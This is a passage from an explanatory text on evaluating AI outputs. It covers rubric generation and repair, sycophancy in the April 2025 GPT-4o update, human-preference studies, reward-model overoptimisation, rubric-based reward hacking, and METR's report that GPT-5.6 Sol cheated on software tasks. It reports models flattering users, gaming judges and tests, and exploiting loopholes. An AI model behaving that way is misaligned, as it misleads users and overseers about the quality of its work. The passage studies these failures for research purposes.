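Other comparisons give similar but less precise results. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026), a study of scoring short school answers, replacing human-written rubrics with generated ones didn't consistently preserve performance. On one dataset, the human rubric was based on the number and variety of the pupil's scientific questions, while the generated rubric emphasised depth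 of understanding. The generated rubric didn't match what the graders had been asked to assess, though an outsider might well prefer it. A model can't infer the graders' instructions from the task alone.

Experts also leave things out. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts wrote fact-based criteria that would prevent misconceptions, while lay users cared more about usability and presentation. A rubric written only by experts could therefore be sound but omit what users notice first.

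### Attacking the rubric

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated rubrics reward false answers. Each task demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. One asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 also checks the designed answer against a *certificate*, which lists the claims the documents permit and forbid. A rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the certificate and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

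The rubric Claude Sonnet wrote for the ivermectin task had a wrong criterion rather than a missing one. It gave full marks on prevention for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of an effect. The answer that made this claim scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents gave no basis for a probability, scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 hard tasks, selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that the researchers derived from the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, but this is partly because the same certificates determined which answers counted as false. Asking the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence lowered Sonnet 5's failure rate from 67% to 49%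 and Opus 5's from 36% to 22%, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

Qin and colleagues rechecked 60 verdicts after swapping the judge, and none changed, as one would expect if the fault is in the criteria. But this was a weak test, because only ten of those cases involved a false answer. Swapping the model that checks answers against the certificate affected the results far more. On the same 45 answers, the failure rate was 33% with Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The study gives good evidence that generated rubrics can reward false answers, but the exact rates shouldn't be relied on heavily.

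The rubrics also did much better on answers that weren't written to beat them. In a small test on 18 of the hard tasks, a model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each. On 13 tasks, at least one answer was honest, and on all 13 the top-scoring answer was honest. A rubric with gaps may be adequate for ranking ordinary answers but not for training, which in effect searches for those gaps.

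### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the gaps in a rubric first. They distinguish omitted criteria from underspecified ones. If a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" checks only for "Paris", an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks because a criterion is missing. A wrong definition of convergence will pass if the rubric requires a definition but doesn't specify what a correct one contains.

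RubricArmor alternately attacks and repairs a rubric. In the attack, an LLM writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric, and a separate LLM confirms that the answer has a serious defect. In the repair, another LLM revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing LLM agrees that the revision keeps the valid criteria. It stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

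Yang and colleagues measured how often each method's rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the request | 70.1% |
| RubricArmor, describing possible defects without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| RubricArmor, writing answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
| Best competing method | 74.0% |
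| RubricArmor in full | 77.1% |

In the second row, where the model only imagined what might go wrong, its rubrics barely improved. Most of the gain came from writing actual bad answers and checking them, an automated version of what happened to the developers with their tweets. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

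RubricArmor can repair only the defects that an LLM detects. If the attacker and the quality judge both miss that elderly walkers need rest breaks, the repaired rubric will still omit them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric. RubricArmor improves on other generated rubrics, but their main comparison doesn't include expert-written ones, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point gap it would close.

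### Revising the criteria, and what it costs

If criteria are never complete, a team can keep revising them. Shankar and colleagues recommend tools that let people refine criteria and grades together. They compare this to how teachers update a marking scheme while grading and then regrade earlier work.

The drawback is that scores from different versions of the criteria are not comparable. When the shop adds its new criterion with a weight of 5, Reply C's score drops from 1.0 to 0.67 even though the reply is the same.

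The shop can still compare its old and new replies if it keeps the old ones and scores them again with the new rubric. This takes much less work with an LLM judge than with human raters. The human labels that the team used to test its judge also follow the old rubric, so someone will have to redo those that the revision affects.

When people score the outputs, repeated items can help separate changes in the outputs from changes in the raters. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* subtracts each person's change on the repeated idea from that person's later ratings. If a rater gave the repeated idea 5 and then 6, while the average for new ideas rose from 5 to 7, the corrected improvement is 1 point instead of 2. A correction based on one repeated item is noisy, so using several is better.

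Rescoring also shows when a revision only made the rubric more lenient. If "most" replaces "all" in the proper-noun rule, the old outputs will score higher too, and the apparent progress will disappear. Rescoring can't show whether "most" was the right standard, and people who have just graded a hundred outputs may be too used to the outputs' faults to decide. The team can at least freeze the rubric while it compares two versions of the assistant. It can write down the gaps it notices, then revise the rubric and score both versions again.

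## Does human feedback itself show what users want?

A team that finds a gap in its rubric can check people's ratings for what it missed. But a rating is also a proxy, and people sometimes approve of outputs that serve them badly. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT partly because of favourable user feedback, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

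OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. An update that April added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

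Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Any thumbs weight above 37.5% favors the flattering reply, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

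Before the launch, OpenAI scored the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran *A/B tests*, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

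The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's account leaves out some of what its employees told reporters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back to the new version daily. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but people had clearly noticed something that the metrics didn't show.

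### A missing test and a misleading signal

OpenAI made two mistakes here. One was that its pre-launch evaluations included no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it. A team can close this kind of gap in coverage by writing the missing test. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

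The other mistake was to treat users' immediate approval as a sign that the update was good for them. A test with ten times as many users would have measured the same approval more precisely and made the launch look even safer. Adding a sycophancy test would have given OpenAI a second, conflicting measurement without correcting the first, and someone would still have had to decide which to believe.

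Human feedback also exposed the problem, first through the testers and then through public complaints. Compliments that are pleasant in one reply may become irritating when they appear in every reply, which could explain why users liked the model in tests and mocked it a few days later. However, people who complain in public aren't a random sample of users, so the backlash doesn't prove that most users disliked the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

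### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

The sycophancy tests appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes a sycophancy score that the company used as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users.

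The drop on real traffic is the better evidence, because OpenAI didn't choose those conversations. But the sycophancy results don't include a figure for how well the score matches people's judgement. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against visible sycophancy may eventually produce a subtler kind. The card also doesn't report long-term satisfaction alongside these results, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the misleading signal as well as the missing test.

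### Do people prefer agreement?

Researchers had proposed that human feedback teaches models to flatter before the GPT-4o case. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, then fitted a model to predict from these features which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people favoured truthful answers too.

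Agreeing with a user is appropriate when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore checked both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They used an LLM judge that had matched their own majority labels on 92% of test items.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
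|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People have a weak overall preference for responses that agree with the user, and some of that preference is justified because the user is right. In Chatbot Arena, agreement was preferred by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that models learn flattery because people like it.

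Their breakdown is less reassuring for Chatbot Arena, where the margin in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment the margin was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. The difference may arise because Arena users are defending their own claims, but the two datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and available answers.

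Raters may also reward gentleness more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters who choose the gentler answer may still want sound advice.

### Style and claims that raters can't check

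Chatbot Arena votes also reflect presentation. The site asks visitors to choose between answers from two anonymous models and turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. In 2024 its operators added a style term, βd, to the difference between the two models' scores, where d is the difference in style, such as length, between the answers and β is how strongly voters respond to it. If two models are equally good and βd adds 0.25 for the longer answer, that answer wins 56% of the time. The operators found that length mattered more than headings, lists or bold text. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment may remove too much, because some longer answers win by containing more useful information.

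Raters are especially likely to prefer a confident, detailed answer when they can't check it. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the persuasive false answer to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

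Crowdworkers then chose between the falsehoods and the corrections with explanations. They usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain why they sometimes chose the falsehoods, because the mistaken beliefs weren't theirs. They had no internet access and probably couldn't tell which answer was right. The test was harsh, since each falsehood was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, but a customer is in a similar position when a refund reply cites a policy they have never seen.

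### Approval now and consequences later

Even a rater who understands an answer perfectly may not know what will come of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people read a hypothetical conflict and an AI reply that either supported or criticised the person asking. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the supportive version relative to the critical one:

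| Measure | Hypothetical conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

People were equally likely to call the supportive and critical AIs objective or fair, so a survey that asked whether the advice was unbiased would have missed the difference between them. The final version of the study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

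The design makes the preference for sycophancy harder to interpret. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Anyone might rate the second chatbot lower, and a balanced adviser could have been rated higher than both. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had little to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow up on what people did. The experiments show that advice can get higher ratings while making people less willing to repair a relationship, but they don't show how often this leaves someone worse off.

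### Ratings without a settled preference

All this assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and later work found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, the same medical treatment appeals more to people when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

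Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, one person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, the researchers compared 281 pairs of ratings, each pair given by one person to two requests with the same meaning. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the pairs, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's controls, and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

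The researchers also classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all ratings. The classification also depends largely on the researchers' view of the content. For instance, they assumed that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting.

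The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, so their inconsistency didn't average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts are not necessarily the correct ones. Part of the pattern may arise because a person who gives nearly everything a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

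They also accept that many comparisons, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, reflect stable preferences. A shop can probably trust customers who say a reply didn't answer their question, but it should be more cautious about a difference between 70 and 80 on a scale for "appropriate tone".

### When raters disagree

Two people with stable preferences can still rate the same reply differently. If they disagree about whether it states the right refund amount, one of them is wrong and the shop can look up the answer. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other comforting, they are answering different questions, and the shop should rewrite the instructions. If one customer likes a reply that uses her first name and another finds it disrespectful, neither is wrong, and no single label is correct for both.

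Many teams treat all three kinds of disagreement as noise and keep the majority label. Suppose 70 of every 100 customers like first names and 30 don't. A judge that approves every reply with a first name always agrees with the majority label but is always wrong for those 30 customers. If most of them are older, the errors of the shop's evaluator fall mostly on older customers. The alternative annotator test doesn't prevent this, because a judge can pass it by agreeing with the majority of the remaining raters.

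One round of ratings can't show whether a 70–30 split is a real difference between people. The split would look the same if no customer had a firm view and each approved 70% of the time at random. The shop can distinguish the two cases by asking the same customers again. Nearly everyone will repeat their first answer if the preferences are real and stable, but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% will if the answers are random. Someone who always reads "helpful" in an unusual way will also repeat their answer, so the shop needs to ask some people for their reasons too.

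A team that finds a real split in what people prefer can train its judge to predict the share who would approve, and report results separately for each group. It may not need to choose one group's preference over another's. The shop could let customers choose how it addresses them, much as OpenAI now lets ChatGPT users choose a personality.

### Could written criteria do better than ratings?

People often approve of things in the moment that they wouldn't defend later. If a written criterion captures what they would endorse on reflection, replacing their ratings with an LLM judge that applies it could bring the evaluation closer to what they want. The GPT-4o case supports this argument, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favored it.

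Some experimental evidence supports this too. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers. Without collecting any new ratings, they added a short exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers. The model then picked more truthful answers than it did without the exchange.

But a written criterion can reward flattery as easily as a thumbs-up button can. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate" users' views. In the social harmony rubric, Claude instructed the judge to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

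The researchers then trained versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 such rubrics and with 20 that played the same values down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to play them down and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The effect was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The differences are modest, even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

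The strongest advantage of a written criterion may be that people can read it. Most people would approve of "supportiveness" as a value but reject the sentence about not correcting factual errors. Nobody can find the rule implied by millions of thumbs-up votes by reading them. This advantage disappears if a model writes the rubric and no one reads it before training.

### Who decides the criteria?

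Someone still has to decide what users would endorse on reflection, and that person can be wrong or have other interests. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and decides when to launch its models. In its first statement on GPT-4o, it promised to explore democratic input into ChatGPT's default behaviour, since one default can't suit 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and claims a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of the behaviour OpenAI wants. Experts are a sensible choice for recognising signs of a crisis, but their training doesn't settle how warm a chatbot should be with everyone else.

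Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. They may have missed the flattery or a harmless warmth, and a lower sycophancy score doesn't show which. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to respond to the complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

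A team can test its claim to know what users would want on reflection. Suppose the shop compares its rubric with customers' ratings on 200 pairs of replies, and in 40 of them the reply with the higher rubric score isn't the one customers preferred. It could show those 40 pairs to new customers, along with what happened afterwards, such as whether the refund arrived and whether the customer had to write again. If the new customers agree with the rubric on 30 of the 40 pairs, that is some evidence that the rubric reflects more than the shop's own taste. If they agree with the original ratings, the shop should change the rubric or admit that it is overruling its customers.

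The shop could still steer the result by choosing which consequences to show, so it should set the questions in advance, vary the wording and ask some people again a few weeks later. It should also publish the criteria and the results for each group of customers so that people outside the team can object. The shop is sometimes right to overrule customers, for example when they would prefer a reply that promises a refund the shop can't legally give. It should then record the rule as its own decision rather than something customers asked for, and include the reason and the name of the person responsible.

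## What happens when a system is optimised against its evaluator?

An evaluator can agree with people on nearly every ordinary output and still mislead a team that optimises against it. Evaluators are usually tested on outputs that were not optimised to score well. Once developers keep only the highest-scoring outputs, or train the system to produce more like them, the evaluator overrates an unusually large share of the outputs. ChatGPT's flattering update in April 2025 came from this kind of optimisation, with users' thumbs-up votes as part of the score.

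### High scores are partly luck

Suppose each refund reply has a true quality q, and the judge's score s is that quality plus an error e:

s = q + e

A reply's score is the sum of its quality, q, and an error, e. If q and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of zero and the same variance, they are interchangeable, so the expected quality at any given score equals the expected error. Each expected value is therefore half the score, and a reply that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2.

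Now suppose quality varies more than the error, with three times its variance. We can treat quality as the sum of three independent parts that each vary as much as the error does. The score then has four interchangeable parts, three of which are quality, so expected quality is three quarters of the score. In general:

expected quality at score s = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

With equal variances, only half of an apparent gain is real, even though the judge would still put 75% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the shop sends the top-scoring of 100 candidate replies, that reply scores 3.5 on average and has a quality of about 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the figures rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the replies keep getting better, but by less than their scores increase.

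Rare, very large errors are worse. Suppose a fault in the scoring program gives full marks to one reply in 1,000, regardless of what it says. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten would get full marks by mistake, and the top scorer would probably be one of them. Because the fault affects good and bad replies alike, that reply would be of roughly average quality. Picking it would gain the shop almost nothing, but it wouldn't make the replies worse than average.

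### How quality can fall

For quality to end up below where it started, the error has to grow through changes that make the output worse. Suppose all the shop's old replies were 100 words or shorter, and a trained evaluator learned from them that longer is better. Let x be the length in hundreds of words, the evaluator's score 4x, and the true quality 4x − x²:

| Length of reply | Evaluator's score | True quality |
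|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 4 | 3 |
| 200 words | 8 | 4 |
| 300 words | 12 | 3 |
| 400 words | 16 | 0 |

This evaluator correctly ranks all replies of up to 100 words, so a test on held-out replies in that range would find no errors. An assistant trained on its scores would improve until its replies reached 200 words. After that, the replies would get worse while the score kept rising, and at 400 words they would be no more useful than an empty email.

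*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" only for this last stage, in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward. Overoptimisation is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

### The 2022 experiment with reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far developers could optimise against a reward model before quality fell. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

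They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. To measure how far the optimisation had gone, the researchers used *KL divergence*, which grows as the answers become less typical of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

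best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. The best-of-n formula has the same shape as the refund example, where α was 4 and β was 1. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt (d = 2.4), and report that it then accurately predicted the results with up to 60,000 (d = 3.2).

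Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. The researchers tried only two sizes of language model, so this may not hold in general.

Gao and colleagues also derive the variance formula but point out that it can't explain their curves. If independent, well-behaved noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as excessively long ones.

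Because the gold model defines what is good in this experiment, the curves don't measure any gap between its labels and what people want. The researchers also considered their language models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and they advise caution in extrapolating to stronger systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same basic pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too. That study used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the overoptimisation.

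### Training against rubrics

Developers now often replace the reward model with an LLM judge that scores answers against a rubric. The model in training writes several answers to a question, the judge scores each one, and the training program makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Three studies tested how this training affects answer quality by comparing the score used in training with a reference score for the same answers: *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

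| Study | Training judge | Reference | Divergence | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points on medical questions | None reported |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new medical credits that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% | Expert labels on about 6,400 marks, for other models' answers |
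| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B plus a bonus for a planted bias | Qwen3.5-27B without the bonus | Scores diverged in 6 of 8 settings | Five authors labelled 120 answers for the planted behaviour |

In the plainest example, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it every 20 training steps on questions outside its training set. On medical questions, scores from both judges, Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, rose at first. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, every science answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

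The widening gap suggests that the model was learning to exploit the training judge, since a judge that was lenient by a constant amount would have produced a constant gap. But Sonnet's errors could also have changed as the answers changed. For example, it might be too harsh on answers that the length limit cut off. Without human grades, the 21-point fall is only Sonnet's estimate of how much the answers got worse.

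In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, ordinary tests of the judges did little to predict their errors during training. Against the experts' labels, with passes and fails weighted equally, GPT-4o-mini scored only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B. During training, however, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their labels can't be used to check whether the panel was right about the trained model's answers.

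The rise from 39% to 65% is also not proof that the model was exploiting the judge. A criterion that the judge has only just begun to credit is more likely than most to be a mistake, even without exploitation, and the share of mistakes will also rise when genuine improvements run out. The better evidence comes from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, on which GPT-4.1 marked the model's answers. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its own figures give about 19%. The model still ended well above where it started, so training with even a weak judge had helped. The second half of the training brought no further improvement, but this was not visible in the training judge's score, which kept rising.

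Wang and colleagues introduced the cause of the divergence themselves so that they would know it in advance. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as a certain format or self-praise. Any gap between the training judge and their reference must come from the bonus, although the reference isn't a stronger judge and may share the training judge's other faults. On a test of instruction following, the original Qwen3-4B model scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3, while the three models that had learned to exploit a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, exploiting a bonus for self-praise also left the model worse than before training, but two other bonuses only reduced the improvement.

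Exploitation became visible between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. It tended to start sooner when the planted feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones before training. With six runs this is only suggestive, but it is plausible, because training would reward such a feature along with the good answers even before the model had learned to use it independently of answer quality. Blind labelling by five authors showed that people could recognise the planted behaviour consistently, but it didn't test how well the reference score tracked quality.

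### Mistakes by the judge and omissions in the rubric

Suppose the shop's rubric includes the criterion "states the amount and the arrival date", and the judge gives credit to a reply that states only the amount. A better judge using the same rubric would avoid that mistake, but it couldn't make up for a criterion the rubric leaves out.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two faults separately. To find the training judge's mistakes, they had the panel mark the same answers on the same criteria. They then used LLMs to describe and sort 53,447 credits that the judge gave and the panel rejected. Three errors were common, in roughly equal shares: the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The shares were nearly the same for both training judges, so splitting compound criteria might help with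 strong judges as well as weak ones.

To find omissions, they had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three LLMs preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric were:

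| Quality (1 to 7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for what they included, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a medical answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

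The panel applied a different written standard in each comparison, so the two differ in more than whether the judges had a rubric. The prompt for the second comparison included a question about conciseness and an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This favoured the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. LLMs did the judging in both comparisons, so the study doesn't show which answers doctors or patients would prefer.

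### Deciding what counts as success

Fixed tests can have the same trouble as rubrics, because someone has to decide which ways of passing are legitimate. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. R&D World reports three estimates from the same runs:

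| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, that the model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves out the attempts with cheating and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is therefore below 20 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 20 hours under the other two rules.

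Leaving the attempts out removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could do if it had to solve the tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation.

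Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says METR usually fails any run in which the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. That is sensible for a coding test, where cheating would leave a user without working software. In customer service, the same rule would fail Claude Opus 4.5 for using the airline loophole that got its user a better result, which some people would call good work. The test program can't settle such cases. METR's figures also don't show why GPT-5.6 cheats so often, though training on automatic tests would reward any cheating that the tests missed.

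### Stronger judges and varied criteria

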